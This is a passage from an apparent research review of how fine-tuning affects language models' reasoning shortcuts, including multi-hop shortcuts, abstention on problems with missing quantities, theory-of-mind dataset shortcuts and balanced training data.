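A low score doesn't prove that a model checks the premise, since one that accepted every hypothesis would score zero. Cheng and colleagues rule out this explanation with two other results. All four models accepted fewer attested hypotheses after fine-tuning, and they also became better at telling valid inferences from invalid ones when names could mislead them. The researchers measured this ability by the area under a precision-recall curve, on which a perfect model scores 100. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on the unaltered premises:

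| Names in the test | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| Replaced with rare names | 61.8 | 71.3 |
| Replaced with very common names | 59.1 | 71.0 |

Swapping names doesn't change whether an inference is valid, so the original model's drop from 66.9 to 59.1 indicates that familiar names had been influencing its answers. After fine-tuning, the drop was less than 3 points. On SNLI, which has few named people or places, the training changed all four scores by less than a point, and two of them fell. Step-by-step prompting also lowered the bias, but it made all four models worse at judging Levy/Holt inferences.

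As a control, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the relations in the training data, which kept the format but made the rules wrong. Models trained on this data performed close to chance, so the gains had not come from learning the format. The study lacks a control that uses the same rules with true statements. Cheng and colleagues credit the false statements for the lower bias, but training on equal numbers of valid and invalid inferences might have had a similar effect regardless of the names used.

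### Skipping the middle of a chain

On multi-hop questions, a model can take a related shortcut by connecting the first and last items in a chain and skipping the steps between them. For example, answering "Which country was the creator of Hamlet a citizen of?" requires knowing that Shakespeare created Hamlet and that he was a citizen of England. But the play is set in Denmark, and plenty of text mentions Hamlet and Denmark together. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang et al., 2025) describes a model that answered "Denmark" even though "England" had been its leading candidate partway through its internal processing.

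More often the shortcut gives the right answer. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model should go from the tower to France and from France to Paris. But it could go straight from the tower to Paris, because many texts say the tower is there. Researchers often test for this by deleting the mention of the country, which leaves a prompt like "The capital of the Eiffel Tower is". If the model still answers "Paris", they classify the question as a shortcut case.

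Yao and colleagues tested whether models skip the middle fact in such cases. They edited facts stored in Llama-3-8B-Instruct using AlphaEdit, which adjusts some of a model's parameters. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Italy, a model asked for the capital of the tower's country should answer "Rome" if it looks up the country, but still "Paris" if it simply pairs the tower with Paris. In about 65% of the apparent shortcut cases, the model gave the answer that followed from the edited fact.

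The other 35% may not all be shortcuts, because edits often fail to carry over to questions that depend on them. On one standard test of edited facts, the same model edited with AlphaEdit got 66% of the single facts right but only 10% of the multi-hop questions. The 65% is also open to doubt, because methods of this type alter the model's internal representation of the edited subject. An edit that makes the model represent the tower as generally Italian could lead it straight to "Rome", without a separate step through Italy.

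Even so, the experiment exposes a gap in the deletion test. A model may have two routes to an answer, using the middle fact when the question supplies it and falling back on the direct association when it doesn't. Deleting the fact shows only that the model can do without it. Changing the fact shows whether it affects the answer. Together, the two tests allow a better diagnosis:

| Answer after deleting the fact | Answer after changing the fact | Likely explanation |
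|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model doesn't use the fact |
| Stays the same | Changes to match | The model uses the fact but has another route |
| Is lost | Changes to match | The model needs the fact |
| Is lost | Stays the same | The model needs some text in that place but not its content |

Other evidence suggests that direct associations still account for many correct answers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of multi-step reasoning, describes a study in which models' performance fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers excluded such associations. Like Yao and colleagues, those researchers tested models that answered without writing out their steps.

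### REALHOP and the deletion of single hops

The clearest deletion experiments on recent models come from Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*. They gave models multi-hop questions together with the relevant text, then removed the evidence for one hop at a time. Their measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), covers only questions that a model answers correctly with the full text:

BNR = average, over those questions, of (deletions after which the model loses the right answer ÷ deletions tried)

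Suppose a model loses the answer to a two-hop question after one of the two deletions, and the answer to a four-hop question after each of the four. The BNR is the average of 50% and 100%, or 75%. Averaging by question keeps the four-hop question from counting for more.

As a control, Tao and colleagues deleted a similar amount of unrelated text. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on five existing question sets. FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors add misleading chains of facts to older sets. The table shows averages for the three models.

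| Questions | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, unrelated text deleted | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

On the three standard sets, the models still gave the right answer after roughly three-quarters or more of the deletions. These questions are about real people and places, so a model may already have known the answer, in which case giving it is not a mistake even though the prompt no longer supports it. But the result means a high score on these tests is poor evidence that a model combined the facts in the text.

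Tao and colleagues then rewrote the questions to prevent models from reaching the answer in other ways. They replaced real names with invented ones and split some facts into two statements that a model has to combine. They also added competing chains of facts that lead to a different answer but fail one of the question's conditions. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, on display at Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, on display at West Museum. A model asked where the son's manuscript is on display can no longer answer by naming the only museum in the text.

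On 790 rewritten MuSiQue questions, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Most of the questions remained answerable, since the models still got 68.5% to 83.5% of them right with the full text. When a model had answered a question correctly, it still gave that answer after about 6% of the hop deletions, compared with at least 89% of the control deletions. Tao and colleagues also rewrote 81 questions from FRAMES, a set based on Wikipedia articles, and the BNR rose from 7–8% to about 89%.

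For a third set, they placed invented chains of facts in documents of up to 575,000 tokens. The BNR was above 96% for all three models, but each had answered only 27% to 41% of the 216 questions correctly, so each BNR is based on fewer than 90 questions. They tested 16 models on this set with the full text. Scores ranged from 26% to 83%, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest.

A smaller experiment on 73 MuSiQue questions separated the effects of the changes:

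| Version | Accuracy, full text | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names and rewritten facts | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| With competing chains as well | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because even with invented names (the middle row), models kept the right answer after about 42% of the deletions. Some of these answers were probably guesses from the remaining text, as when Leeds is the only city in a text about Dana. Adding competing chains made such guesses much less likely to be right. The models were the same in every row, so the rise to 91.3% reflects better questions rather than more careful models.

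Unlike the unsupported-conclusion rate, the BNR counts any failure to give the right answer after a deletion, whether the model abstains or confidently names the wrong museum. A model that always follows a competing chain when its evidence is missing would have a BNR of 100% without ever abstaining. Tao and colleagues also caution that the BNR doesn't show whether a model used a hop internally, for the same reason that deletion alone couldn't settle the Eiffel Tower case.

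Their analysis of wrong answers is more relevant to unmet conditions. With all the evidence present, between 64% and 70% of each model's errors on the rewritten MuSiQue questions, or 11% to 20% of all the questions, exactly matched the answer at the end of a competing chain. Such a chain supports its answer only if one ignores a condition, such as whether someone is a son or a nephew. These errors resemble rule overfitting, except that the correct chain was also available and nobody had fine-tuned the models on the rules involved.

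### What fine-tuning adds to pretraining

To attribute an unsupported conclusion to fine-tuning, one has to know what the model did beforehand. The link between "nobody is" and contradiction in SNLI is easy to attribute. General text doesn't come with SNLI's labels, so a model can only have learned the link from the fine-tuning data. Pretraining still affects which cues a model adopts. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the same data, BERT used three contradiction cues that RoBERTa did not use.

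The models already had attestation bias before Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned them, so it came from earlier training. Because they tested the same models before and after fine-tuning, their study can isolate the effect of the new examples, which made unsupported conclusions less common. Fine-tuning can also make models much worse at inference. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on shuffled rules as a control, its score fell from 77.4 to 56.3 on Levy/Holt and from 90.0 to 52.9 on SNLI.

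The multi-hop experiments provide much less evidence about fine-tuning. A direct link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris almost certainly comes from pretraining, and Yao and colleagues looked for it in a model they had not trained on multi-hop questions. Tao and colleagues used invented names to limit recall, but they tested each model only as its developer released it. Pan and colleagues cite one study that compared models before and after fine-tuning. When the prompt contained distracting facts, the pretrained models guessed a plausible answer, and fine-tuning led them to look up the middle fact instead.

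Rule overfitting predicts that fine-tuning a model on fully supported reasoning will make its unsupported conclusions more common, but none of these studies tested this. Researchers could do so with the REALHOP questions by running the same deletions before and after fine-tuning and recording what the model answers when it no longer gives the right answer. If fine-tuning causes rule overfitting, abstentions should become rarer and confident wrong answers more common, even if the BNR stays the same.

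## Mathematics and social reasoning after supervised and reinforcement training

Researchers have tested the same models on mathematics before and after fine-tuning, a comparison that the multi-hop studies lack. They deleted quantities from word problems and counted how often each model abstained. Small open models abstained much less often after training that rewarded only correct final answers. Supervised training sometimes had the same effect, and the choice of training examples mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

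### Why a reward for correct answers ignores missing facts

In one problem from GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres, so he runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week. The rule behind this answer requires all three quantities. If the problem leaves out the sprint length, we can conclude only that he runs nine times that length each week. A model that still answers "540" has made up the 60 metres to complete the rule.

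Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a reference answer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward in mathematics is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and the usual training problems all have an answer. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, its expected rewards are:

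answering: p

abstaining: 0

Abstaining never earns more reward than guessing, so training makes abstention rarer wherever guesses sometimes succeed. Because these problems include all the information needed to solve them, a model that checks for all three quantities before multiplying gets the same reward as one that multiplies without checking.

Now suppose that some problems are unanswerable and that abstaining on those earns a reward of 1. If q is the probability that a given problem is unanswerable, the expected rewards become:

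answering: (1 − q) × p

abstaining: q

With q at 10% and p at 60%, answering yields an average reward of 0.54 and abstaining yields 0.10, so the model does worse if it abstains on everything. It has to find signs that a particular problem is incomplete. But if p is only 5%, answering yields 0.045, and abstaining is better rewarded even though the problem probably has an answer. This kind of reward therefore can't distinguish problems that lack necessary facts from problems that are too hard for the model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes that outcome with a related method, in which the prompt indicates the size of the reward for "I don't know". The trained model also abstained on answerable problems that were beyond its ability.

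### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP test before training, and to 8% after ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning.

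The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. Only "I don't know" earned a reward on these problems.

| Model | UMWP abstentions, ordinary training | UMWP abstentions, 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy, ordinary training | GSM8K accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
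| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

The three larger models kept most of their accuracy on GSM8K, where every problem has an answer, so they had evidently learned to tell complete problems from incomplete ones fairly well.

One of the altered problems shows how hard that can be. In the original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The altered version doesn't say where the numbers start. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits every stated fact, since the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 have the right average, but so do the numbers from 1 to 69 without 7. Checking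 the answer against the problem therefore wouldn't reveal the mistake. The model has to check whether a different answer would also fit, which it did after training on the mixture.

Shi and colleagues also found that abstention on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, rose from 9% to 99% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. However, all 1,032 questions in that test were unanswerable, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

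The right proportion of unanswerable problems varied. A share of 1% had little effect, while at 50%, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45% accuracy on answerable problems, compared with 55% after ordinary training. The smallest model learned to abstain only when the share reached 30%, possibly because reinforcement can strengthen only replies a model already gives occasionally, and this model almost never said "I don't know". Some of the lost accuracy may come from bad labels, since training penalises a model for solving a problem wrongly labelled unanswerable. When Shi and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 13% of o3-mini's alterations were faulty.

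"I don't know" is also not the most useful reply to the question about James. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, used a graded reward for incomplete problems:

| Reply when the sprint length is missing | Reward |
|---|---|
| "How long is each sprint?" | 1.0 |
| "Nine times the length of a sprint" | 0.6 |
| "The problem doesn't give enough information" | 0.3 |
| "Assuming 60-metre sprints, 540 metres" | −0.3 |
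| "540 metres" | −1.0 |

They graded replies to 274 incomplete problems in the same five categories. Training only for correct answers lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B from 22.8 to 8.7, and that of Qwen3-14B from 29.2 to 5.3, while both became much better at competition mathematics. When about 30% of the training problems were incomplete and replies to them earned the graded reward, the models scored 51.7 and 57.2. With a plain reward for "I don't know" instead, they scored 48.7 and 49.4, so most of the gain came from including incomplete problems in training. The test somewhat favours the graded reward, since it uses the same categories. *MIRA-Math* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a model must ask for the exact missing quantity and then use the reply to solve the problem.

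### Doubts that don't change the answer

*AbstentionBench* traces the loss of abstention across the training stages of Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Supervised tuning improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question but sharply reduced it when the context lacked a required detail. Reinforcement training on checkable answers then lowered abstention further. The researchers suggest that the supervised data contained too few questions with missing details.

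They also compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics. Both had learned by imitating written reasoning, which is supervised training, so the drop can occur without reinforcement training.

The mathematical part of that test includes a version of GSM8K with all the text before the final question deleted, which would leave only "How many total metres does he run a week?" *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed a single quantity from each of 582 GSM8K problems, which is closer to an unsupported case. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct abstained on 44% of them, and s1.1, a reasoning model built from it, on 16%. DeepSeek-R1 also abstained on about 16%. But reasoning models don't always abstain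 less. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 56%, compared with 47% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from the same company.

Most of the reasoning models seem to have detected the gap. In 95.5% of its responses to these problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the problem might be unsolvable, on average at about the second step. It then continued for an average of 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 on complete problems, and usually answered anyway. The rate of such remarks on complete problems would show how many of them the model produces regardless of the gap. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to abstain.

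Here the model does check the rule's conditions, but it states the conclusion even after finding one unmet, much as the small arithmetic models came to ignore the steps they had written. Training such a model to look for missing facts would achieve little unless its final answer also came to depend on what it found. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach by prompting the model to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as it detects that information is missing.

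Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to formulas with undefined variables, and it then abstained less often on incomplete GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-R1 abstains on only 6% of those formulas, so about 47 of the 50 examples probably showed a model failing to abstain when it should have. The experiment is good evidence that a few bad examples do harm, but it doesn't test whether complete, correct examples would do the same.

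### Missing facts and irrelevant facts

Some tests add an irrelevant fact to a problem instead of removing a necessary one. These require different abilities, as four versions of the James problem show:

| Sprint length | Extra fact | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | None | 540 metres |
| 60 metres | The track is 400 metres long | 540 metres |
| Missing | None | Unknown |
| Missing | The track is 400 metres long | Unknown |

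A model can reliably ignore the track and still make up a sprint length when none is given. Another model might detect all missing information but abstain on the second version because it treats any mention of a track as a sign that something is wrong. The last version is probably the hardest, because the track length is the right type of number and 9 × 400 = 3,600 looks like a reasonable answer.

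*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports an example in which a model's answer changed with the extra fact in the question. The problem mentions 14 items but no price, and the question asks for the total in dollars. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the total could not be determined. When it began by saying that Jones sells each item for $3, the model answered $42. The study counts the second answer as accepting a fabricated premise, but the question could also be asking what the total would be at that price, which would make $42 correct. The study also reports that models answering questions about encyclopedia passages sometimes misattributed the invented fact to the passage, which is a clearer fault.

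### Tests of models from 2026

The models in most of these experiments are small or old. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 99 flawed problems that mathematicians submitted for a research-level test and reviewers rejected. A model got credit only for identifying the flaw. GLM-5 did best with 49.5%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B (43.8%), GPT-5 (43.1%) and Gemini 3 Pro (41.4%), while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6%.

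A model could be good at solving problems and still miss most of the flaws in them. Qwen3-235B solved 56% of the easier well-posed problems, more than Claude Opus 4.5 did, but identified only 2.7% of the flaws. The flaws include contradictions as well as missing assumptions, so these scores don't measure responses to missing facts alone. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

Results from November 2026 are much better, though they come from another subject. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answer questions about land use from satellite images and can always answer "insufficient evidence". When that was the right answer, GPT-6 Astra gave it in all 36 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, and the older Gemini 3 Flash in 5.

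GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 39% of its runs on questions that required recognising something in an image, usually without having looked at an image. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in only 4% of its runs on these questions, so its near-perfect record on the unanswerable questions did not come from a general tendency to abstain. The best current models can abstain when the evidence is insufficient and the format invites it. A word problem that seems complete doesn't invite abstention, and success with satellite images doesn't show that the same models would notice a missing quantity in such a problem.

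### Teaching a model that 4 + 6 = 12

All of this assumes that fine-tuning can teach a rule, but a model might only be memorising the form of its examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, tested this by teaching models false arithmetic, a method they call Misleading Fine-Tuning. One type of false rule adds a constant to every sum. If the constant is 2, then 4 + 6 = 12. The fine-tuning data contained about 3,000 examples of bare arithmetic and no word problems. The models were then tested on word problems, such as how many cows a farmer has after starting with 4 and buying 6 more, where the right answer under the false rule is 12.

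Another version changes what the digits mean. Each digit from 1 to 8 is written as the next one up, 9 is written as 1, and 0 stays the same. A chef who divides 35 potatoes among 23 dishes then puts 3 in each, because 35, 23 and 3 stand for 24, 12 and 2. After fine-tuning with the new digits, models of 3 to 8 billion parameters got more than 90% of the bare arithmetic right, and generally more than 80% of the word problems. Chen and colleagues report that the models could also apply changed operations to word problems, and that larger models often did this better.

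This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach an abstract rule. The answer 12 contradicts the arithmetic in ordinary text, so it can't have come from pretraining, and no fine-tuning example mentioned cows. To reach 12, a model has to recognise the story as an addition problem and apply the new kind of addition. The researchers trained the models to answer directly, because a model that first wrote "4 + 6 =" would have turned the story into a training example.

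But the test problems supply every number the rule needs and describe situations where it applies. They don't show what the model would do if the farmer bought 6 sheep, which leaves him with 4 cows, or bought an unstated number of cows. A model that answered "12" in either case would have learned the rule without its conditions.

Fine-tuning a model on false arithmetic would help show whether it learned the shortcut in pretraining or fine-tuning. If the model answers "10" when the number of new cows is missing, it may have had that habit since pretraining. If it answers "12", it has made up the 6 and applied a rule that only fine-tuning could have taught it.

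### Supervised tuning, DPO and KTO

Besides reinforcement, alternatives to supervised tuning include direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses single answers labelled good or bad. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data and compared supervised tuning, DPO and KTO on Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. These are average accuracies for four of their nine patterns, with the 10% result before the arrow and the 90% result after it.

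| Pattern in the training data | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: the right answer is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

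The table only partly supports Shuieh and colleagues' conclusion that, in mathematics, DPO and KTO are relatively robust and supervised tuning is more susceptible to shortcuts. DPO and KTO were far more accurate than supervised tuning, but they already were with 10% misleading data. Supervised tuning did not get worse with more misleading data, and it improved by 10 points on one of the two patterns.

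The methods also differed in how much they changed the models. Supervised tuning made three passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003. The DPO models may have been less affected by the planted patterns just because they stayed closer to the original models.

The last row shows the largest effect. When the correct answer was "no answer" in 90% of the training examples, the accuracy of supervised models fell to 10.8%, presumably because they had learned to give that reply regardless of the document. If so, this is rule overfitting in reverse, since the models abstained even when the document supported an answer. This limits how many unanswerable examples a developer can add to supervised training.

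### Stories about what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a typical test story, Sophie and Frank find an onion in a box. Sophie leaves, and Frank moves the onion. Sophie still believes it is in the box. The rule behind this inference has two conditions: she saw the onion there, and she didn't learn that it was moved. Her belief about the onion is first-order, while Frank's belief about what she believes is second-order.

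Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in four of the eight sets of social reasoning questions they examined in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules for guessing the answers, then wrote the rules as programs and ran them. In a set of stories called ExploreToM, answering with the room if only one is mentioned, and otherwise with the last container mentioned, gives the right answer 87% of the time without using any information about who saw what.

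They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ExploreToM in three ways and tested it on new ExploreToM stories and on Hi-ToM, another set.

| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, answer only | 96.1% | 34.0% |
| Reinforcement with written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |

All three methods produced nearly the same result, with high scores on the familiar stories and lower scores than the untrained model on the others. Hi-ToM is an awkward choice of test, though, because a single shortcut solves 95% of it. Some of the drop may be only because the shortcuts in ExploreToM don't work there.

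Zhong and colleagues had language models rate the written reasoning out of 10 for logical consistency and faithfulness to the story. After reinforcement training on ExploreToM, consistency fell from 4.5 to 1.0, while faithfulness rose from 3.2 to 9.8. The model had stopped inventing events, but its reasoning no longer led to its answer.

The same kind of training had the opposite effect on OpenToM, a dataset in which the researchers found no shortcuts. Logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3, and accuracy rose from 46.4% to 89.1%, compared with 83.1% after supervised training. The two methods tied on first-order questions, so the whole difference came from second-order questions and questions about attitudes.

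Zhong and colleagues tested whether the models used the relevant facts by changing a word or so in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer changed. On OpenToM, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, while the accuracy of the model given reinforcement training with written reasoning fell only from 89.1% to 81.2%. The reinforcement-trained model must therefore have still answered correctly at least 79% of the questions it had got right before the change, compared with at least 59% for the supervised model. Like the edits to the Eiffel Tower's location, this test changes a fact instead of removing it, so it doesn't show whether the model would abstain if the fact were missing.

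These gains may come from writing out the reasoning rather than from reinforcement itself. The supervised models were trained on answers alone, with no reasoning to imitate. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement but had the model answer immediately, its accuracy on OpenToM was 78.7%, lower than with supervised training. Writing out the reasoning evidently raised accuracy within reinforcement training, and it might do the same for supervised training. They did not test this because good written reasoning is expensive to collect.

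## Path dependency and balanced sampling

Besides rule overfitting, the Chain-of-Knowledge study warns that a model may come to depend on one rule because its training data contained too many examples of it. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues used balanced sampling, giving every rule the same number of training examples. They report that models trained on this data still applied rules without the supporting facts.

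### What path dependency means

Zhang and colleagues mention path dependency once, as a possible result of overfitting to a particular rule. They do not define or measure it. They probably mean that a fine-tuned model tends to use the rule or reasoning route that appeared most often in its training data. If 900 training examples infer a person's city from an employer and 100 infer it from a spouse, the model may start with the employer for every new person.

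Path dependency is a choice between rules, whereas rule overfitting is the use of a rule whose conditions don't hold. Suppose a text gives Dana's employer, the employer's city and her husband's home, and these facts all point to Leeds. A model that always reasons from the employer prefers one rule, but the text supports its answer. If the text leaves out the employer and the model still reasons from it, that is rule overfitting. A model could also overfit both rules without any path dependency, by using them equally often and ignoring missing facts in both.

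A model's preference for one rule over another can be justified. If the employer rule holds 65% of the time and the marriage rule 90%, a model should prefer the marriage rule when both apply, but equal sampling gives them the same weight.

Other researchers use "path dependent" for a different effect, in which the result of training depends on the order of the examples. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained small transformers on invented profiles governed by rules, such as that anyone called Bob must be a builder. On one schedule, 40% of the profiles broke the rules throughout. On the other, the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%, for about the same total. Both groups of models then trained only on profiles that followed the rules. Afterward, both almost never broke the rules when prompted to write freely. But when given a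 prompt that met a rule's condition and left the conclusion to be filled in, the models from the rising schedule gave less probability to a wrong conclusion than the others did.

Counting examples would not reveal this difference, and equalising the counts would not remove it. In a second task, the network had to infer from four examples whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string. All 100 training runs succeeded when one version of the task dominated early in training, compared with 22 of 100 when both were equally common throughout. The unequal schedule moved from 90:10 to 50:50, averaging about 70:30, so the experiment changed the overall proportions as well as the order.

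### Equal numbers for every rule

Zhang and colleagues don't compare equal with unequal sampling in the main text or the appendix. The study therefore provides no evidence that path dependency occurred or that equal sampling reduced it.

The published counts also suggest that the number of examples per rule was equal only among rules of the same length, if at all. The training data with invented names had 1,993 examples of 2-hop rules and 400 each of 3-hop and 4-hop rules. The study's text gives 203, 159 and 158 rules of these lengths, or about 10 examples per 2-hop rule and 2.5 per longer rule. A table in the study instead gives 326, 172 and 146 rules, or about 6, 2.3 and 2.7 examples per rule. By either count, a 2-hop rule appeared on average at least twice as often as a longer one.

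Balancing the rules also doesn't balance their conclusions. Of the seven rules the study prints as examples, five conclude which country something belongs to. If the full set is similar, questions about countries would dominate the training data even if the rules were perfectly balanced. Trial-and-error answers also mention rules that the reasoner tries and abandons, and the study doesn't report balancing those. These answers contain 2.2 times as many reasoning steps as the plain ones, so more than half of their steps probably belong to abandoned rules.

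The closest it comes to measuring a preference is a count of how long the rules in the models' outputs were. The last column gives the row totals.

| Rules in training | 2-hop rules used | 3-hop rules used | 4-hop rules used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hop | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 2- and 3-hop | 83.7% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 111.0% |
| 2- to 4-hop | 47.2% | 24.6% | 28.2% | 100.0% |

The two shares in the middle row add up to 111%, which can't be right unless some outputs used rules of both lengths. If one is wrong, either 83.7% should be 72.7% or 27.3% should be 16.3%.

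Zhang and colleagues conclude from the table that training on longer rules makes a model use them even when a shorter route is available. The bottom row partly supports this, since longer rules made up 29% of the training examples but 53% of the rules the model used. But two-thirds of the test questions came from longer rules, so a model that used suitable rules would also have used longer ones more often than they appeared in training. Showing a preference would have required counting the rules used on questions that both a short and a long rule could answer.

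Accuracy on 2-hop questions is somewhat better evidence. It fell in six of eight comparisons when the researchers added 4-hop rules to the training data. In the largest drop, the plain Llama model's correct answers on unseen rules fell from 39 to 21 out of 201. But this would be a preference for the rarer kind of rule, whereas path dependency is a preference for the most common route.

### What equal numbers leave unchanged

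A small calculation shows why balancing the rules can't prevent rule overfitting. It uses yes-or-no questions such as "Does Dana live in Leeds?" under the closed-world convention, where the right answer is "no" unless the text proves "yes". One model answers "yes" whenever a question looks like a use of the employer rule or the marriage rule, without checking any facts.

| Training set | Employer rule, facts present | Marriage rule, facts present | Unsupported cases | Score of the model that ignores the facts |
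|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rules | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Equal rules | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| Equal rules and unsupported cases | 500 | 500 | 500 | 66.7% |

Changing the split from 900 and 100 to 500 and 500 doesn't affect this model's score, because the correct answer is still always "yes". Adding 500 unsupported cases lowers its score to 1,000 out of 1,500. A model that checks the facts scores 100% on all three sets, but checking improves the score only on the third.

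Balancing the labels alone doesn't help much either. We could make half the answers "no" by asking "Does Dana live in York?" when the text says she works for Veltro and Veltro is in Leeds. All the facts are present, and we can assume that nobody lives in two cities. But a model can score 100% by comparing the city in the question with the city in the text, without using the fact that Dana works for Veltro.

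The word "balanced" can therefore describe quite different datasets:

| Groups in equal numbers | What stops paying off | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Preferring the most common rule | Every example may have its facts, so ignoring them costs nothing |
| Labels | Always giving the most common answer | A cue may still predict the label |
| Labels for each value of a cue | Using that cue | Other cues, or combinations of cues, may predict the label |
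| Supported and unsupported cases | Giving the conclusion every time | Unsupported prompts may be recognisable without reading the facts, for example because they are shorter |

The balanced version of SimpleLogic had the same number of examples with each label for every number of rules, but it recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy because other cues remained.

### Shuffled premises

Researchers can also balance the order in which premises appear, by shuffling them. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, did this with short chains of arithmetic:

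a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. What is c?

The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network from scratch to answer arithmetic problems modulo 23 immediately. When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the network solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though it had trained on neither length. By changing the network's internal activations, they confirmed that it worked through the steps one at a time.

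With shuffled premises in training, accuracy fell to about 40% on five-step problems. Most errors came from steps that subtract a variable. In the example above, a network can ignore the variables and add and subtract the numbers in order, since 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 is the right answer. This fails if the second step is b = 3 − a, because the minus sign applies to everything in a. The table shows accuracy on shuffled problems by the number of steps that subtract a variable.

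| Problem length | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| 4 steps | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
| 5 steps | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

A random guess would be right about 4% of the time, so on the hardest problems the network had learned nothing useful.

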